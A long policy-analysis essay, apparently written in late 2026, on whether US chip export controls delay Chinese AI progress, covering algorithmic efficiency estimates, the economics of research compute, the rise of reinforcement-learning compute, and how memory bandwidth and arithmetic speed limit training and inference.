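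Encryption is a difficult case because it is built into nearly every connected device, and replacing it everywhere will probably take years. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, US security agencies issued a joint statement in December 2026 on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The agencies and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft also urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Thezvi thinks AI's new capabilities could be terrifying if American closed models did not have a large lead. But the 93-day lag that Raschka measured that week would cover only the beginning of the switch.

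Attackers also benefit from falling prices. AISI estimates that, at advertised rates, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker who can afford many attempts doesn't need a reliable model. K3's record on The Last Ones suggests a one in ten chance of success per attempt. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. Real defenders could make this much harder by noticing the failed attempts and blocking the route the attacker was using.

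Chip controls only provide time to prepare defenses. Pilz and colleagues warn that AI developers may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that these tools may need legal permission to work inside sensitive networks. They want developers to test new models for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments early. They also point out that a model would be a poor choice for defense if its developers couldn't reliably control it.

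### Where attackers keep the advantage

In some fields, a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A cure also has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, which better software only partly speeds up.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that investing in defensive technology can make widely available AI safe, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI development. If they are right, a delay of a year or two postpones the danger without leaving enough time to remove it with better models.

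Chip controls may not even buy time in biology. AlphaFold, a protein model from 2020, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same period. A training run of that size doesn't require a large stock of restricted chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting the physical steps instead, through controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Those measures don't depend on having the better model, though governments need time to put them in place.

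Better models also help defenders less once performance approaches a ceiling, because attackers' models are then almost as good. Pilz and colleagues argue that defenders with more chips could still run more copies of their models, for instance to search more code for flaws. A chip advantage could therefore still help after the lead in models is gone, provided that more searching is enough to stop the attack.

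## Do better algorithms replace compute or depend on it?

The delay that chip controls cause depends on how fast better methods cut the need for compute and on who can use those methods.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one lets a producer manage with less of the other, as with gas and electric heating, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. For a single developer aiming at a fixed level of performance, a better algorithm always substitutes for compute. For two rivals, the important quantity is the ratio of their effective compute, which is each side's compute times the compute multiplier of its methods. Suppose one side has ten times as many chips as the other, and someone finds a method with a multiplier of 4.

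| Who uses the new method | Stronger side | Weaker side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Both sides | 40 | 4 | 10 to 1 |
| Only the weaker side | 10 | 4 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Only the stronger side | 40 | 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Both sides, but the multiplier is 8 on the larger cluster | 80 | 4 | 20 to 1 |

If training compute doubles every six months, the weaker side's delay falls from about 20 months to about 8 when only that side has the method. The method makes up for most of the missing chips, but only until the stronger side adopts it. A method that works better on a larger cluster complements chips. In the example, it increases the delay to about 26 months even though both sides use it.

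### How long a method stays exclusive

DeepSeek publishes its methods, while the leading American developers keep many of theirs private, so secrecy currently favors the side with more chips. But secrets don't last long. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives two examples. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, while knowing only the outline of its design. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Ho has heard secondhand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

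A developer that learns a new method must still train a model that uses it. Ho assumes that a new training run takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving. He also observes that MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research compute.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. A developer a few months behind can adopt efficiency gains that others have proven, which helps it stay close to the leader but not overtake it. To keep the ratio at 2.5 to 1, the weaker side would have to find another fourfold improvement of its own each time the last one spread. Based on Ho's examples, that could be every few months.

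### Methods that work better at larger scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* introduced a distinction for judging whether hardware restrictions can work. Compute-independent methods save the same proportion of compute in runs of any size, while compute-dependent methods save a larger proportion in larger runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which kind has mattered more. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance in language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, though nobody had shown which algorithms were responsible.

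The team began with ablation experiments. They replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The components included how the model represents word order, how it keeps its internal numbers within a useful range, and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Most of the changes cut compute by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the changes saved only a factor of 7.9 when combined because the gains partly overlap. Published estimates for better data, mixture of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

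The LSTM, a standard design for language before the Transformer, reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted the usual scaling law to each. The exponent α, which sets how fast the error falls as compute rises, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the removable part of the error by 14 percent with an LSTM and 19 percent with a Transformer, so extra chips help a developer more if it has the better design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute.

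The team also trained a Transformer with components from around 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, so later component changes seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of each. In 2020 a study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of the increase into model size. In 2022 the study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. In large runs, following the older advice wastes more compute as the runs grow, so switching to the newer advice saves more. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from published formulas and did not measure it.

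They then extrapolated to the scale of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from the LSTM to the early Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, the team compares them by their logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

On this measure, two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that the team could reconstruct. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain the team assumes for hardware over ten years.

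A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline model. In a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but ever more compute, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. Part of what researchers record as new algorithmic progress may be the growing benefit of an old invention at larger scale, which a developer whose compute stopped growing would not get. Chinese developers already have the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but a chip shortage would limit how much more they gain from these and from any future invention whose benefits grow with compute.

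### How far the scaling result can be trusted

The experiments were tiny by current standards. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so DeepSeek's V3 is more than 20,000 times larger than the largest of them. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The results for 2023 extrapolate to more than 10,000 times the compute the team tested. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, although the two changes would still account for most of it.

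Better tuning of the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort on learning to scale Transformers. The study covers methods only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, on which developers have since spent much more. Its figures for data and mixture of experts come from other people's work. It treats mixture of experts, the main source of V3's low cost, as a constant twofold efficiency gain. If that is right, V3's design doesn't change the ratio of two developers' effective compute once both use it.

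In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. He points out that GPT-2 and V3 are almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs don't differ enough to explain such a gain. Ho suspects that much of it came from better training data, including text generated by other models. He adds that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

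Better data could help small developers proportionally as much as large ones. If so, it would reduce the compute China needs to reach a given capability, but it would close the gap with the United States only if American developers lacked equally good data.

### How fast the need for compute falls

The 22,000-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study that Ho also led. It found that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a little less than a threefold reduction each year. The study covers only pretraining.

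Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models. Google DeepMind, which competes with Chinese developers, paid for the work and employs two of the researchers. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the increase in capability that extra compute brings and b is the quality of a developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives about sixfold a year.

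The result depends heavily on k, because if k is low, little of the improvement came from compute and the rest must have come from better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations imply that the need for compute falls four- or fivefold a year, while the third implies twentyfold. Their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they included only models with the best methods at each date, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

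| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Largest runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the capability frontier | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

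The ranges are not strictly comparable. Gundlach and colleagues' range reflects only their test of the exponents, and the last is one researcher's overall judgment, centered on twentyfold. In early 2026, Ho's own best guess was tenfold a year with post-training included, and he gave an 80 percent chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold.

Studies disagree partly because they measure progress at different performance levels. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the measured pace of algorithmic progress in image recognition can differ by a factor of about ten between an easy threshold and a hard one. Even old methods can reach an easy threshold with enough compute, so newer methods save less compute there.

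Ho and colleagues also estimate how fast models would improve if compute stayed constant. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 points of that (range 0.1 to 0.5). A developer with a fixed stock of chips might therefore keep improving its models at roughly half the pace. This assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale and that someone keeps finding them.

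### Why catching up looks faster

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress rather than progress at the frontier. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post also published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines catch-up progress as the fall in compute needed to reach a given score, starting from the first model to reach it. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best achievable capability under a given assumption about compute. Nobody can observe this directly, because it would require knowing how well older methods would have worked with today's compute.

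Catching up is easier because a follower knows that the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, set one of the records in the data. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band and had a much lower estimated training compute. The post concedes that nobody had invented a tenfold improvement in that week.

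A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, both with a reputation for inefficiency, were driving the result. When the post's writer removed them, the average yearly reduction changed only from about 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted the correction but pointed out that, besides the inference costs of reasoning models, newer models may fit the benchmarks too closely. The exact average means little because the yearly reductions for single score levels range from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. Still, the writer and the commenter both expected the next year's reduction to exceed tenfold for one particular score.

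The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a government trying to delay a capability. If compute requirements fall twentyfold a year, a tenfold shortage of compute delays a follower by only about nine months, compared with about two years at the threefold rate. The catch-up rate is less informative for a government trying to keep a lead, because a follower loses the advantages of following once it reaches the frontier.

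### Experiments also need chips

Developers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. According to Epoch AI, most of what AI developers spend on compute goes to experiments. One reason is that small trials can mislead. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers can also make the opposite error and discard an idea that would have worked only with more compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson describes a literature review and some small tests, which suggest that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

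The Transformer partly contradicts this, because its inventors used about as much compute as was already common. Inventing a method may therefore take less compute than showing how valuable it becomes at scale.

How badly a chip shortage hurts research depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, designing better tests or choosing more carefully what to try. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how strongly a producer shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive compared with compute, and a developer responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, then σ is 2. Values above 1 mean that the inputs are substitutes, values below 1 that they are complements, and zero means that the producer needs them in fixed proportions. A common formula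 for research output is

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is the work of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The following table shows what happens to output if γ is one half and a developer loses 90 percent of its research compute.

| σ | Research output that remains | Researchers needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
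| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited researchers could raise output to only 20 percent of its old level. Export controls would then slow a country's discoveries however many researchers it had. With a σ of 2.58, a country with enough researchers could largely avoid this slowdown.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They mainly wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research, but σ also matters for export controls. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They compared changes in this relative price with changes in research compute per employee, and estimated σ at 2.58.

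They then changed one assumption, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. Instead of raw research compute, they used the number of experiments a developer could run near the size of its largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the models have grown so quickly. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments at all.

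The data don't show which of these answers is right. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and only two come from DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The ratio fits poorly with Epoch AI's statement that most compute spending goes to experiments. Applying it throughout also makes the number of large experiments constant across the data, which particularly weakens the estimate of −0.10.

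The estimate of 2.58 uses better data but also has a problem. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. More recent work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as one possible bottleneck, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves its role to future research.

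Even if large experiments are necessary, a developer with few chips may be able to run many that are large relative to its own models. If it has a tenth of its rival's compute and trains models that need a tenth as much, it can run the same number of experiments close to the size of its largest models. DeepSeek, for instance, tested V3's 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models before relying on it. Such a developer would learn which methods work at its own scale, but might miss those that help only in training runs too large for its chips.

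### Whether a shortage speeds up discovery

Like Lin and Heim at RAND, Ho doubts that developers short of compute will innovate more than rivals with plenty of it, but he grants that a shortage makes them more willing to try risky ideas. A failed experiment costs more when the training run is many times larger, so the biggest developers may prefer methods they know. He credits DeepSeek with original work, including V3's compressed attention memory and the reinforcement learning method behind R1.

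But Ho thinks richer developers have greater advantages. They can run more experiments and gain more from methods that improve with scale. They can also pay more. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. He concludes that developers short of compute are more likely to fall behind in innovation than to get ahead, and probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

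The historical evidence for this is only suggestive. OpenAI and Google had money, staff and data as well as chips, and Ho concedes that some of their inventions may not have required much compute. In January 2025, Hampton acknowledged in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* that a single Chinese breakthrough comparable to the Transformer could speed up the country's progress. He thought it unlikely, partly because developers may need growing amounts of compute to test new algorithms.

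A less common version of the argument is that export controls might speed up AI progress worldwide, because Chinese developers would work on efficiency and publish what they found. The LessWrong user Archimedes suggested this in *Archimedes's Shortform*. Ryan Greenblatt replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, perhaps the main one, so any such speedup was unlikely to outweigh the slowdown from having fewer chips.

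## What reasoning models did to the demand for chips

Most measurements of algorithmic progress concern pretraining, which used nearly all training compute until 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, and gave developers two other ways to use chips. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning (RL) and with more time to think about each question. On the AIME mathematics exam, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing the best of 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent.

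Those last two gains came from running the same model many more times per problem. A developer with more chips can therefore get better results from the same model, but this takes far more compute. A thousandfold increase added 19 percentage points.

### Why RL is mostly inference

In pretraining, a model learns from existing text, but in reinforcement learning (RL) it has to write the text it learns from. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), which comes mostly from work done at Meta, describes a typical setup in which the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems for every update. Each attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens, so one small update can require about 11 million tokens of output.

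Some of that output doesn't improve the model. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the average, so the training signal is zero. Agents that write software need even more attempts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a thousand copies of a model trying in parallel to add the same missing feature to a program, each in its own copy of the code.

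Khatri and colleagues divide their chips into generators, which produce the model's attempts, and trainers, which update the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so training takes more arithmetic. But a model generates tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and only 5 to 20 percent in RL. If generators ran at 5 percent and trainers at 35 percent, generation would take about 70 percent of the chip time.

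### How quickly RL grew

Until reasoning models appeared, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI then increased reinforcement learning (RL) compute about tenfold between o1 and its successor four months later, o3. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart that suggested the two were equal.

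The Hindustan Times reported that by October 2026, RL and related techniques took up over half of American companies' compute, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. The newspaper gave no source for these figures and did not say which techniques it counted. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes a shift in the same direction at Scale AI, which helps developers train models. A manager there said RL was involved in over half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells the practice environments that RL needs, so it benefits if people believe demand for them is widespread.

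Outside estimates of RL compute can be far off. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* put the RL training of DeepSeek's R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 percent of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek later reported only 147,000 chip-hours for R1. Each H800 would have had to run faster than its 16-bit peak to perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so the estimate was almost certainly too high unless DeepSeek's count left out part of the work.

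### What more RL buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring the returns to RL. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the RL compute, A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 50 percent of the gain at C_mid, 90 percent at three times C_mid, and 99 percent at ten times. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of its longest run, and the results up to 100,000 hours closely matched the forecast.

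The curve applies to one model and one set of problems, and developers can raise its ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but increased its final score. The larger model takes more compute to pretrain, and the higher token limit takes more compute per attempt. A developer with a better pretrained model therefore keeps an advantage during RL, which is a reason to doubt that RL makes earlier investments in chips obsolete.

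Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones. The curves let a developer detect this before committing scarce chips to a full run, and the researchers published their method for anyone to use.

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), is more pessimistic about the returns. He compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more compute for thinking raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the effect of 100 times more thinking. A chart for o3 showed a similar pattern.

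He attributes this to how little information RL provides. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that each token of pretraining text can teach a model up to 16 bits at first and a few bits later. A grade of right or wrong provides at most one bit for an entire attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long.

Scaling RL was nonetheless inexpensive at first because developers were spending so little on it. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training bill by only about 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over and that further gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

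Ord's evidence is thin in places. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, and the slopes come mainly from one mathematics exam. They also describe the RL methods of 2024, which were immature. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, doing the model's final calculation in higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, although the same change made little difference once the rest of the method had improved. American companies evidently disagreed with Ord about the value of more RL, since they later gave it over half of their compute. That is evidence that they expected RL to be worth the compute, but they have not published the curves that would show whether it was.

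### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to contradict the idea that progress depends on ever more compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later stages of training.

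In Epoch AI's round-number example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, and the new reasoning methods could have matched its performance with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more time, experiments and problems to train on than it had. It was also under commercial pressure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch analyst who believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 coded worse than a smaller Anthropic model.

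The smaller training run did not reduce OpenAI's need for chips. Epoch AI, relying on press reports and projections, estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A government that judged demand by the size of the largest training run would have concluded that it had fallen. Epoch AI also expected training runs to start growing again with GPT-6, because developers could no longer get large gains by expanding a training stage that had started out tiny.

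### Was the crossover temporary?

Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could make good reasoning models, and expected it to pass quickly as spending on RL rose. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that models as good as R1 would become very cheap for many developers, while a few companies, probably including DeepSeek, would spend far more on stronger ones. His prediction was therefore about who could build the best reasoning models at any given time.

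Epoch AI estimated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to around fourfold a year. Grok 4 and the spending reported in October 2026 suggest that this roughly happened, so the releases of 2026 are a fair test of whether AI progress depends on compute.

Costs did rise as Amodei expected. In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) found that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model required. It judged that three of them, including Meta and xAI, were getting little for their money, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were in the lead.

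But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all released strong reasoning models in 2026, and the delay between American and Chinese models hardly changed. R1 appeared four months after o1, as Rhodium Group notes. In October 2026 the Hindustan Times put Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and in December, by Raschka's measure, Moonshot's newest model was 93 days behind. Over the same period, RL had grown from a minor use of American developers' compute to the largest. If the money and chips needed for RL had shut out other developers, the delay should have grown.

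Copying from stronger models helped some followers avoid part of the cost. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, trained reasoning models on examples written by other companies' models, then did their own RL with less than 1 percent (Nvidia) and less than 0.01 percent (Microsoft) as much compute as pretraining. Amodei was right that the best models would become much more expensive, but wrong, at least through 2026, that only a few companies would soon be able to make good ones.

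### RL on scattered and weaker chips

The shift to RL could weaken the controls because generators don't need to be close together. When DeepSeek pretrained V3, its chips had to exchange data in every layer of the model. In RL, each group of generators can run its own copy of the model. It sends its finished attempts, which are small text files, to the trainers and receives updated parameters. Khatri and colleagues let the trainers get several updates ahead of the generators so that neither had to wait for the other, and found that a limit of eight updates worked best.

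A rough calculation suggests this might allow training to be split between cities. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes if each is stored as an 8-bit number, so sending them to another city over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take about nine minutes. If R1-Zero ran on the 512 chips that DeepSeek lists for R1, each update took a little over a minute, so the distant generators would be about eight updates behind. A link ten times as fast would keep them within one update. However, Khatri and colleagues tested tolerance for this kind of lag on a model more than 80 times smaller than V3, and they did not study training across cities.

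A country could therefore combine chips, including some weaker ones, from several data centers that would be too small or too far apart for ordinary pretraining. Amodei described Nvidia's H20, which he wanted to ban, as less efficient for training but more efficient for sampling (generating output). As sampling becomes a larger part of training, a rule that blocks the best training chips but permits good sampling chips restricts less of the training work.

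Distance was already becoming less of an obstacle in pretraining. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company had to pretrain the model across more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough compute. Spreading the work out changes where the chips can be but not the number of operations. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips can still generate only about a tenth as many attempts. It also needs a good pretrained model to start from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* and similar work treat pretraining and post-training as linked, so that developers have to decide how to divide a limited budget between them.

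In some fields, the supply of training environments may limit progress more than the supply of chips. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay points out that a thousand copies of a model can practice on a thousand copies of a program, but can't all practice buying things on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of human labor. Scale AI's manager told Kantrowitz that skills learned through RL often fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. If so, developers need environments for each kind of work, and extra chips are of little use until those environments are built.

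### How many copies can run, and for how long

Reasoning models have made the number of chips more important for deployment. Ord estimates that early reasoning models wrote about 30 times as many tokens as ordinary ones to reach their best scores. Agents that work on a task for hours write many more. A fixed number of chips can therefore serve far fewer long requests than short ones.

If a country has 100,000 chips for running models, and each generates 1,000 tokens per second across all its users, the fleet produces 8.6 trillion tokens a day. The per-chip rate is invented, since actual rates depend on the model and the chip. The table compares this fleet with one a tenth the size. The long task in the table uses 2.5 million tokens, the limit that the UK's AI Security Institute set for each attempt in its hacking tests.

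| Type of work | Tokens each | Daily total, 100,000 chips | Daily total, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 17 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Answer with reasoning | 15,000 | 580 million | 58 million |
| Long agent task | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 350,000 |

The smaller fleet could give every person in China a short answer each day, so a chip shortage on that scale would hardly affect a country that used AI only as a chatbot. But the same fleet could complete long agent tasks for at most one person in 4,000 each day. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, a task takes about 14 hours, and the larger fleet can run 2 million agents at a time while the smaller one can run 200,000. Heim's comparison of AI systems to virtual employees applies much better to this kind of work than to chatbots.

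Agents would probably fare somewhat worse than the table suggests, because generating each token takes more work when the preceding text is long. Better methods, such as those in DeepSeek's V4, reduce that work, but they help both fleets. A developer short of chips could also use more RL to train its model to solve problems with fewer tokens. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL improves results about as much as three times as much thinking. That was an excellent trade when RL took little compute, and it may still be one for a model with enough users. But RL runs on the same chips that serve users, so a developer with a small fleet has to serve fewer people while it trains.

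The size of a country's chip fleet can be hard to judge from its best-known developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Owners of the remaining chips could run many more agents if they found the work valuable enough.

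A single dangerous use, by contrast, needs very few chips. To run 100 long hacking attempts in a day, a group would need about three chips, or 0.03 percent of even the smaller fleet.

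## Which properties of a chip should the rules limit?

An export rule has to describe chips by numbers that exporters and customs officers can check, so officials must guess which property will limit AI developers for as long as the rule lasts. Nvidia has designed several chips to avoid the limits they chose.

### What each property limits

Arithmetic speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second, limits pretraining. The training text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once and keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The same applies when a model processes a long prompt and when reinforcement learning updates a model on finished attempts.

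Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters most in pretraining. In inference, and in the part of RL where the model generates outputs, a chip needs fast links only to the small group of chips running the same copy of the model.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory. It usually limits how fast a model generates text, which makes it important for both inference and RL. Memory size determines how many chips it takes to hold a model and how many users' conversations fit in memory alongside it. DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so it fits on a server with eight H20s, which has 768 gigabytes, but not on one with eight H100s, which has 640.

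### Why generating text depends on memory

A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory, and it uses each of them for only one multiplication and one addition. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, stored as 8-bit numbers. It takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so the fastest it can write for a single user is

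3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second.

With one user, an H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second from memory and generates about 57 tokens per second, although RAND puts the H100's arithmetic speed at 6.7 times the H20's. The H100's arithmetic speed is enough to generate about 14,000 tokens per second with this model, and the H20's is enough for about 2,100, so both chips leave nearly all of their arithmetic speed unused when serving one user.

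A chip serving many users at once reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so total output rises with the number of users until arithmetic speed becomes the limit. If reading the parameters were the only demand on memory, the H20 would reach that limit at about 37 users and the H100 at nearly 300. The H100's total output would overtake the H20's at about 44 users.

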